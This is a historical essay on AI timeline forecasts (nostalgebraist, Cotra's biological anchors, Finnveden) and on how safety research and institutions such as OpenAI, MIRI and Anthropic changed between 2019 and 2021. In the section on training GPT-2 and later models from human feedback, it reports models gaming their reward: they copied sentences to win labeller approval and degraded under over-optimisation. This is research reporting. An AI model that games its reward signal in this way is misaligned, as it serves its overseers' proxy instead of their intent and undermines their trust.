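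Russell did not find this reassuring, because breakthroughs are hard to foresee. His example was the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933, within a day of Ernest Rutherford dismissing the idea of useful atomic energy. Russell thought safety research was urgent even though nobody could predict from compute trends when AGI would arrive.

Language has since turned out to need less of a breakthrough than he expected. Much of the progress came from enlarging a network design that already existed when he wrote. People can reasonably disagree about whether training models to reason at length was one of the missing breakthroughs, because reinforcement learning is an old idea but its success here was new.

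The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist knew language models well from building a GPT-2 bot that wrote thousands of posts. Days after GPT-3 appeared, nostalgebraist (2020) called its announcement "a disappointing paper". He wrote that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2, and that everyone already knew bigger models were better. He also doubted that it was learning new tasks from the examples in its prompt. OpenAI had given it 50 solved problems before testing it on arithmetic. He thought a model that could add would not need that many, and he could not see what it would learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49.

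Other readers objected that confirming a prediction at a hundred times the scale was itself important. One of them, dxu, pointed to tasks on which scores had stayed flat or erratic up to 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion. If greater size could suddenly make some tasks possible, a still larger model might manage the rest. nostalgebraist thought the jumps were indistinguishable from noise, and the graphs could not settle the disagreement because they included only one model at the largest size.

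His one clear prediction, that people who wanted to use such a model would always prefer to fine-tune it, was wrong. OpenAI soon began selling access to GPT-3 through prompts, and he later admitted that this had "blindsided" him. He also withdrew his claim that the GPT-3 paper was nearly the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable. He still thought that OpenAI's talk of models learning from examples had confused people.

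His longer essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), is the most careful of these objections because he accepted Gwern's argument that loss would keep falling with more compute and that a good enough predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. He disagreed only about speed. He thought the abilities that matter might emerge only with the last small reductions in loss, which might take 100 more tenfold increases in compute instead of one.

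nostalgebraist argued that nobody had properly measured how much smarter GPT-3 was than GPT-2, which was the enthusiasts' evidence about the speed of progress. A prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can infer which task is intended, and larger models improve at both. Another writer, janus, had found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it had often not attempted a translation. The examples mostly served to specify the task. On many of OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did only about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller, so either the tests were missing most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had achieved very little.

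He expected future language models to be useful but "banal". They would make each kind of mistake less often without becoming smart in any new way, and would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. When he published the draft in November 2021, he added corrections. A method from that March had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He had also written that sudden jumps in ability were very rare, but early results from a large collection of tests showed some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

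In a reply to the essay, janus explained how small improvements could still have large effects. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model can therefore go from useless to reliable on a long task just by making fewer mistakes. nostalgebraist had not considered this. He answered that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly because an odd word rarely ruins it. The argument applies only to tasks where a single mistake can ruin the result, as is often true of mathematical proofs and computer programs, and only while a model's accuracy is passing through the right range.

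ARC scores show that by 2026 his forecast about abstract reasoning had failed for the systems laboratories built. But they don't show whether it would also have failed if laboratories had only made GPT-3 larger. janus had pointed out that once a model like GPT-3 writes down a mistake, it continues as if the mistake were true. Newer models can detect an error partway through their reasoning and go back, so one wrong step no longer has to ruin a chain of 100.

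## How timelines changed in 2020

While Gwern, Jones and their critics argued about GPT-3, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy was finishing a much more systematic attempt to forecast AI timelines from compute. Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI as transformative as the industrial revolution might arrive. Her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) went up on LessWrong on 18 September, with a warning that its conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's view. Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she had begun the work in about May 2019, a year before GPT-3. The project grew out of discussions with Amodei and Christiano.

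### The compute needed with 2020 methods

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) first asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained one, so she looked for biological quantities that might be similar and called them anchors. Her main estimates start from the brain.

She estimated the brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP/s and guessed that a human-designed model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second" (the time the model takes to do what a person does in one second). From the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks, she estimated that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

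The scaling laws come in at the next step, which estimates how much data a model of that size needs:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of training examples. The scaling laws that OpenAI published in January 2020 imply the same exponent. If the terms for model size and data shrink at the same rate, data has to grow as model size to the power 0.076/0.095, which is 0.8.

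H is the effective horizon length, the time a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For predicting text it is one token. Cotra thought that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Natural selection produced that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training for it might take equally long trials. As a smaller example, she estimated the cost of training a model to master an unfamiliar video game in an hour. With 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, 3 × 10^9 parameters and a horizon of 3,600 seconds, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. (Her printed sum has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but the total is right.)

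She also listed ways to avoid long horizons. People can reward each short step, and a model can imitate experts or build long decisions from short pieces of reasoning. The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. In one simple calculation, a share q of the training data concerns behaviour lasting one second, the same share of the rest concerns behaviour lasting ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

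She therefore split the brain-based estimate into three, and added three other anchors:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 10^17 FLOP per dollar | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | $10^11 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 | $10^14 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | $3 × 10^16 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | $3 × 10^17 | 30% |
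| Brain-sized network, long horizon (about a year) | 10^38 | $10^21 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | $10^24 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | | | 10% |

The medians come from combining whole probability distributions, so they differ from the results of putting only the central values into the formula. For the medium horizon, the central values give about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, seven times her median.

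The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (32 years), which comes to 10^24 FLOP, only about three times what GPT-3 used. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because existing systems needed far more experience than people do to learn, and because human technology usually takes far more resources to make than its natural counterpart. For the genome anchor, she assumed that a model needs only as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million, but a horizon of several years. For the evolution anchor, she imagined 10^21 worm-sized nervous systems, each computing at 10^4 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds.

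Cotra then lowered the probability that a transformative model would need little compute. If one took only slightly more than DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, which used about 10^23 FLOP, she thought some company would already have built it. She ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's and partly discounted those up to 10^27 FLOP. Jones had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of spending that July, because he thought companies had not noticed what they could afford. The disagreement has little effect on Cotra's central date because her discount removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, and that anchor has a weight of only 5%.

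### From compute to a date

Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford such a run. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her assumptions:

- **Hardware:** the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a million-fold improvement by 2100.
- **Algorithms:** the compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3 years, up to a total gain of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold.
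- **Spending:** the largest run costs up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country, with GDP growing by about 3% a year.

She estimated that hardware could improve about 144-fold in 20 years. More efficient transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from cheaper production once designs stopped changing so fast.

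The medium-horizon anchor shows how these combine. At 2020 prices the run costs $3 × 10^17, about 1.5 million times 1% of US GDP (some $200 billion). If algorithms improve at the middle of Cotra's range, the cost falls by a factor of 1.74 a year while the budget grows by 1.03. So:

t = ln(1,500,000) / ln(1.74 × 1.03) ≈ 24 years

The run becomes affordable in about 2044. The date is 2042 if the halving time for algorithms is 2 years, and 2046 if it is 3 years. This simple calculation assumes that someone will be willing to spend the full 1% by then, and it leaves out the levelling off, which would make the date later.

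Cotra's full model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Cotra gave her own median as about 2050. She also published conservative and aggressive versions, which *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists. The conservative version had a median of 2090 and gave a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The aggressive version had a median of 2040 and gave a 45% chance by 2036, compared with 18% for her best guess.

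These dates assume much slower compute growth than OpenAI had reported in 2018. At OpenAI's rate of 11.5-fold a year, the largest run would grow from GPT-3's compute to 3 × 10^34 FLOP in a little over ten years, but it would cost several hundred times US GDP even if compute prices fell as Cotra expected. The limit on spending rules out such a run, much as it had in Carey's analysis.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

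Cotra based her estimate of size on the brain and did not use GPT-3's test scores. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast from those scores in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*.

GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions were all trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed for efficient training. The extra text raised the small models' scores, so a plot of scores against size understates the benefit of larger models. Finnveden instead plotted scores against loss, then used the 2020 scaling laws to calculate the compute needed to reach each lower loss. He grouped the tests into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and rescaled each so that random guessing scored 0 and the best possible performance scored 1. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the results.

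Most categories improved at similar, fairly steady rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as expected from the smaller models' results. Arithmetic and unscrambling words were exceptions, where models made no progress at first and then improved very fast. He thought these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has found the trick. He took the overall pattern as evidence against both large surprises from scaling alone and a sudden halt in progress.

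| Increase over GPT-3's compute | Cost at 2020 prices | Finnveden's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | About $100 million | Near-perfect scores would be somewhat surprising |
| 10,000-fold | About $10 billion | Near-perfect scores are possible |
| 100,000-fold to a million-fold | $100 billion to $1 trillion | Near-perfect scores are more likely than not |

Better algorithms and cheaper hardware might reduce the last cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. He expected that a model with near-perfect scores could automate customer service and much of a research assistant's work, though probably not most of the economy.

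Finnveden knew that OpenAI's scaling laws contradicted each other at large scales, and he used the one that accounted for the supply of data. Under that law, the best model size grows as about the 0.57 power of compute, which is much closer to Chinchilla's 0.5 than to the 0.73 in OpenAI's advice. His forecast was therefore less affected by the error in OpenAI's 2020 advice.

Finnveden's curves approached their ceiling at about the number of parameters that Cotra had derived from the brain, which he counted as some evidence for her estimate. The evidence is weak because her 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 to 10^18 parameters and his curves extended far beyond any data. He was also unsure whether horizon length was a coherent idea. He later added PaLM to the graphs, and then PaLM-2 and GPT-4, although he had GPT-4's scores on only a handful of the tests (Finnveden 2023, *PaLM-2 & GPT-4 in "Extrapolating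 GPT-N performance"*).

### Who changed their forecasts, and why

There were many predictions of human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys since 1972, and AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018. But showing that someone changed their mind after an event requires two estimates from that person, one recorded before it and one after.

In August 2020, Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, published a new forecast alongside his 2015 one, predicting that AGI would arrive sooner than he had previously thought. His example prompted *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, in which LessWrong users posted their own probability distributions. Fourteen people took part, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*. Because Irpan's forecasts are five years apart, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of GPT-3 from that of other developments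 in that time. Most of the thread records only what participants believed that month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped set up *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*, had some of the shortest timelines in the thread. He reasoned that if transformative AI could be reached within the next five tenfold increases in compute, it would probably arrive within about five years. This implied that compute would grow tenfold each year, almost exactly the pace OpenAI had reported in 2018. His forecast combined that trend with a belief that scaling could produce transformative AI. Another participant objected to giving so much probability to the next few months and years, arguing that there was plenty of evidence against AGI arriving that soon.

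Open Philanthropy's estimates for the year 2036 give a longer record:

| Date | Source | Chance of transformative AI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Karnofsky, for Open Philanthropy | At least 10% |
| 2020 | Cotra's bottom line | About 15% |
| 2022 | Cotra's revision | About 35% |

The first figure is a lower limit and comes from a different person, so the rise between 2016 and 2020 may not reflect a real change. A larger and better documented change came in the two years after Cotra's report.

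The compute trend alone seems to have had little effect on people's timelines. Garfinkel lowered his expectations because of it, and Hernandez raised his only modestly. Cotra used the scaling laws for her estimate of data, and Finnveden used them to convert loss to compute, but neither said the laws had changed their mind about dates.

The written evidence is strongest for GPT-3, which changed Gwern's mind about scaling and led Jones to drop everything else for AI safety. Finnveden thought GPT-3 was more impressive than its test scores suggested. Cotra was more reserved, noting that GPT-3 had not done anything that would require a typical person to learn something new, so it did not answer her question about long horizons.

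Others hardly changed their timelines. Legg's central date is still 2028, and GPT-3 did not impress nostalgebraist. The only evidence that Amodei grew more confident in scaling is his own recollection in interviews years later.

### Objections to the biological anchors

David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors. Cotra treated them as rival hypotheses and took a weighted mixture. Treating them as separate measurements of the same quantity would give a narrower range. For example, if one estimate is 10^34 FLOP and another is 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two powers of ten, combining them as independent measurements gives 10^36 with a standard deviation of 1.4 powers of ten. An equal mixture has the same average but a standard deviation of 2.8. Cotra's choice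 seems better here because evolution and a child's upbringing are not two noisy measurements of the same thing, and at most one of them is a good guide to training compute.

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method of forecasting AGI from biology. Alexander paraphrased him as saying that people keep making these forecasts, that they never work, and that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another one that puts AGI 30 years away. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and also expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant.

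Moravec's record partly supports him. The dates Moravec forecast in the 1970s were too early, but from the mid-1980s his predicted date stopped moving later. Defenders of Cotra's report say that her method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to around 2050. If so, the method does not always give a date 30 years away.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions that the report explicitly avoids, about how people will develop transformative AI and how closely its arrival must follow the compute estimates. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses he had heard, but argued that the method could still set limits on when to expect transformative AI. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the median of 2050, the figure people usually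 quoted, much less informative.

nostalgebraist objected that the result depended mostly on Moore's law. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable, and the details of the anchors hardly matter. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* made a related complaint. Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute that training would need and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending, which turn that compute into a date.

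### Cotra's revision and the later verdicts

In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her most important reason, ahead of any new measurement of compute, was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. Instead of doing nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science, it would only need to automate most of machine-learning research, because that would speed up the development of everything else. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so short horizons became more plausible. Chinchilla moved her estimate slightly later. Her method bases the model's size on the brain, so a scaling law that requires more data per parameter raises the compute needed for training.

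Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model added AI that speeds up AI research, and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and hardware prices. But they had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch put the growth at 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which had improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

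Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years, because many researchers had worked directly on image recognition and nobody could yet work directly on a transformative task. Hernandez and Brown had suspected an error in the other direction. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. The calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how much it mattered:

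| How fast algorithms improve | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| Halving every 2 to 3 years (Cotra) | 2042 to 2046 |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 2037 |
| Threefold a year (Epoch AI) | 2030 |

The last row assumes that somebody would spend 1% of US GDP on one training run in 2030. With a budget of $10 billion, the date would be 2032 or 2033.

Scott Alexander concludes in the same review that progress has been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra supposed, and that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. He still thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did. Because AGI has not arrived, Alexander is comparing the model with current opinion. The corrected model's date of 2030 matches what many people now believe, but they could all be wrong about how much compute AGI requires.

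Alexander also says that Cotra's short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. He seems to confuse two measures. He relies on results from METR, which tests finished models and records how long the tasks they can do would take a person. Cotra's horizon is the length of the trials used to train a model, and she allowed that skills learned in short trials might carry over to long tasks.

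Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another AI safety group, had argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices. Cotra's best guess gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

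## How research priorities and institutions changed, 2019 to 2021

Some safety researchers were changing what they worked on while forecasters disagreed about when AGI would arrive. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and their co-authors had trained AI systems from human preferences in Atari games and simulated robotics. In September 2019 a team at OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-2. The scaling laws paper came out four months later and GPT-3 eight months later, so neither publication can have prompted the move. But two members of the team, Amodei and Tom Brown, also worked on scaling.

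### Training GPT-2 on people's choices

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. Their method had three steps:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of a passage, and a paid labeller picked the best one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the texts that labellers picked. It started as a copy of GPT-2, because it had to understand language to judge it.
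3. Reinforcement learning adjusted GPT-2 so that it wrote text with higher scores.

The reward in the last step included a penalty:

reward = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the probability the adjusted model gives that text, ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the adjusted model makes a text ten times as likely as the original did, the penalty is 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model close to ordinary English, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. Without it, the model produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

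The method worked well for changing style. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when they had asked for cheerful text and 86% of the time when they had asked for vivid description. Summaries were harder. The team collected 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences:

| Version of GPT-2 | New sentences, news articles | Accurate summaries, news articles | New sentences, Reddit posts | Accurate summaries, Reddit posts |
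|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 6 of 30 | 96% | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate human-written summaries | 84% | 19 of 30 | 97% | 8 of 30 |
| Trained on people's choices | 2.5% | 29 of 30 | 29% | 26 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 70% | 20 of 30 | 94% | 11 of 30 |

Copying made the summaries truthful, and labellers preferred them to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. The researchers, however, thought the human summaries were better. They suspected that labellers who wanted to work fast were only checking whether a summary copied the article. Labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the trained model's output. The model had learned to produce what the labellers rewarded, which was not what the researchers wanted. Christiano had warned of this kind of failure in 2016, though here the consequences were trivial.

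In a more alarming failure, a programming error in one training run reversed the sign of both the score and the penalty. The model therefore learned to write the text that labellers would like least, while still writing fluent English. The labellers had instructions to reject sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

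*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that OpenAI chose to work with language because games and robotics tasks do not capture the complexity of what people value, and because people express complicated wishes in words. Two of the laboratory's longer-term safety proposals also needed AI that could use language. In debate, two AI systems argue while a person judges, and in amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants. Amodei similarly told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", for which GPT-1 had been too limited.

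Scale mattered to this work because the researchers needed a model that wrote well enough for human feedback to be worth collecting, and larger models wrote better. The researchers did not say that they expected AGI soon, or that it would come from language models.

### A small model that beat a large one

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using GPT-3-style models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They blamed the earlier copying on poor data, so they changed their collection method and had labellers compare two summaries at a time, in large batches between rounds of training. According to OpenAI, about 80 contractors earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per summary, which removed one incentive to rush. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers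 agreed with each other.

Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on feedback from almost 65,000 comparisons, to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback scored about 70%, or 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. Both feedback models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although their feedback had covered only Reddit posts.

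For this task, then, human feedback improved results more than a tenfold increase in model size. The comparison somewhat favours human feedback, because collecting it took thousands of hours of labellers' time and the team had no budget left to spend the same effort on better human-written summaries for the imitation model. Size still helped. Doubling the reward model's parameters improved its accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of training comparisons improved it by about 1.1%.

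Too much optimisation made the summaries worse. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually, summaries with higher predicted scores were worse. One heavily optimised model's summary of a question about taking up gymnastics at 28 was a garbled, abusive demand to change a policy.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were partly motivated by longer-term concern about misaligned AI. An invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They therefore wanted methods that would keep working as models grew, and eventually methods for tasks whose results people cannot easily judge.

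Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model on feedback took about 320 GPU-days. If each chip ran at the 30 × 10^12 FLOP/s that Jones assumed for GPT-3's chips, that is about 10 petaflop/s-days, or 7% of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size on 300 billion tokens. Because pretraining required most of the compute, safety researchers who wanted to do this work had good reason to join a laboratory that already had a language model.

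### MIRI's change of plan

MIRI also changed direction in 2020, though not toward language models. Since 2017 its leaders had put most of their effort into a largely unpublished search for new foundations for AI that would let people build a system they could align. They wanted to avoid relying on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which neural networks learn.

In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might come and how difficult they thought alignment was.

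The announcement does not mention GPT-3 or the scaling laws. Timelines clearly mattered to the decision, but Soares did not say that MIRI's own had become shorter in 2020, and MIRI could have judged the project too slow even if they had not. MIRI also credited its working conditions during the pandemic, when many of its researchers had moved to shared houses in the countryside and found that they tested and dropped ideas faster.

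MIRI's leaders were still pessimistic about most of the alternatives and expected their next projects to differ from what was popular elsewhere. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the 2017 work. Work on abstract theory continued, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents and another for reasoning when none of the hypotheses being considered is exactly right. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, had not abandoned theory and gave MIRI $4.38 million that year, roughly two-thirds of the donations MIRI received.

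One MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, worked on the prosaic AI that Christiano had described in 2016. His largest project of the year compared 11 proposals for making such systems safe. For each, he asked whether the training goal was the right one, whether the system would adopt it, and whether the result could compete with less careful designs.

### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI had also begun to release larger language models carefully. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), published on 14 February, announced GPT-2, but OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model. It cited "concerns about malicious applications", meaning that people might use the full model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text. It released larger versions over the following months, leaving time between them to study the risks and benefits, and released the full model in November.

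Critics responded the next day. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning, set out a case for releasing the model because nobody had yet argued that side carefully, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI had been right. It also argued that judging how people might misuse AI takes experts from several fields, including people who know the relevant history.

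Other groups followed OpenAI's example for a while. OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, a company that shares AI models, had declined to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of their text generator, Grover.

In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, and did not suggest that the model itself might pursue harmful goals. The staged release, which OpenAI described as an experiment in responsible disclosure, was connected to scaling because OpenAI expected later models to be more capable. Holding GPT-2 back did not slow the work on its successor. Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Amodei argued for scaling language models as fast as possible while delaying their release, and that Altman agreed.

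### OpenAI's for-profit arm

The clearest effect of compute on an institution came on 11 March 2019, when OpenAI created a company alongside its original charity. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power as well as new algorithms, and that it had decided to grow much faster than it first planned. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers over the coming years.

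The new company, OpenAI LP, could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the charity, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy sat on the board.

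Compute was not the only reason for the change. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018, as Fortune (2019) reported. Fortune also mentioned that rival laboratories belonged to companies with their own cloud businesses and did not have to pay market prices for computing, a disadvantage for OpenAI that donations could not remove. In July 2019 Microsoft, which had its own cloud business, agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

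In March 2019, OpenAI said that its daily work would not change and that it would focus on developing new technology rather than commercial products. It also repeated a promise to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even at a loss to investors, if this would prevent a race that made safety hard to prioritise. In June 2020, it began selling access to GPT-3. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for compute, which made it hard to put off earning money, and its cap on investors' profits did not reduce that need.

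### Forecasting as safety work

OpenAI also had safety staff whose job was to measure AI progress. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that most members of his Foresight team had been physicists. He hoped their measurements would help laboratories choose research topics, and help politicians and people considering a career in the field decide how seriously to take AI. Without them, he thought, people discussing what AI could already do and people discussing what it might do later would keep talking past each other.

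The scaling-law research also had close ties to people concerned about safety. The acknowledgments in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" thank Christiano, Cotra and Chris Olah, who studied how neural networks work internally. Few of the people who could have questioned publication were therefore outsiders to the project.

### Anthropic's founding

Amodei, Olah, policy director Jack Clark and others left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic with Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown. Two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment, according to a May 2021 *Financial Times* report quoted in Matuschak's notes, *Anthropic AI*. Anthropic announced the same month that it had raised $124 million. Gwern estimated that GPT-3's compute cost $5 million, so this would have paid for about 25 such runs.

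The founders gave their fullest explanation two years later, in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It cites the growth in training compute and the scaling laws as reasons to expect rapid progress, and says the scaling laws helped justify training GPT-3. Kaplan later gave the US Senate almost the same account of compute growth and the scaling laws.

In 2019 the founders thought progress might still stall at several "walls", such as logical reasoning, long-term memory and combining text with images. As AI systems overcame some of these, most of the founders became more confident that rapid progress would continue. They noted that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, which left room for more spending.

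The essay argues that safety research needs the most advanced models, for four reasons:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods, including debate, work only with large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods and the properties of models change with size.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can provide convincing evidence.

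In a 2023 essay, Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on advanced models might speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but that too much caution could leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the leading ones. Its founders also conceded that developing AI might have biased them toward expecting rapid progress. The essay is good evidence of how they justified the company at the time, but it does not explain why they could no longer do this work at OpenAI.

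### The charge that safety researchers sped up the race

Some critics who also fear AGI accuse Amodei's circle of bringing it closer. They say the group measured the returns to scale, publicized them, built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then started another competitor. They also blame the researchers for making the models useful. Training on human feedback turned a program that continues text into a product that follows instructions, and Stiennon and colleagues had shown that such training could make a small model more useful than a much larger one.

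Hao's reporting supports part of the charge. In her account, a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 helped win over Bill Gates, the last doubter about Microsoft's investment. Amodei then wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a supercomputer Microsoft was building, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted a large lead so that OpenAI would have time to make its models safe before less careful competitors caught up.

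The ideas also spread as researchers changed employers. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the GPT-2 preference paper, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them.

Defenders reply that others would have scaled anyway. Before GPT-3 appeared, Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Another group published work on learning summaries from human feedback at about the same time as Ziegler and colleagues. The Baidu team had measured how errors fall with more data in 2017, so safety researchers did not discover scaling by themselves. In an online discussion in 2020, one reader estimated that OpenAI's faith in scale had put it a handful of years ahead at most. Gwern answered that this was a large share of the time left if timelines were short,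 and that many companies could have built something like AlexNet years before anyone did.

After GPT-3, Google's leaders rejected an internal proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and Facebook's leaders were not interested. In Hao's account, most large companies in the US and China committed serious money only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This delay weakens the argument that other companies were about to scale up by themselves, since they would probably have moved sooner. It also weakens the argument that the published scaling laws were enough to start a race, since companies would then have moved in 2020.

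The criticism therefore applies more strongly to building the models and turning them into products than to publishing the measurements. ChatGPT relied on both GPT-3's successors and training on human feedback. Nobody knows how much time was lost as a result, because nobody can observe what Google would have done without OpenAI. One critic guesses at least a few years.

Some defenders also argued that early scaling makes later progress smoother, because if laboratories use the available compute now, less of an overhang remains for someone to exploit suddenly. This helps only if the gains from extra spending run out before AGI, since otherwise spending sooner brings AGI sooner.

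Anthropic defends human feedback as real safety research because later methods built on it and because it makes AI more helpful to people studying safety. It adds that developers may invest in alignment if they see that it makes models more valuable. Critics can cite the same commercial value as evidence of harm, so this defence depends on whether the added safety work outweighs the faster AI development.

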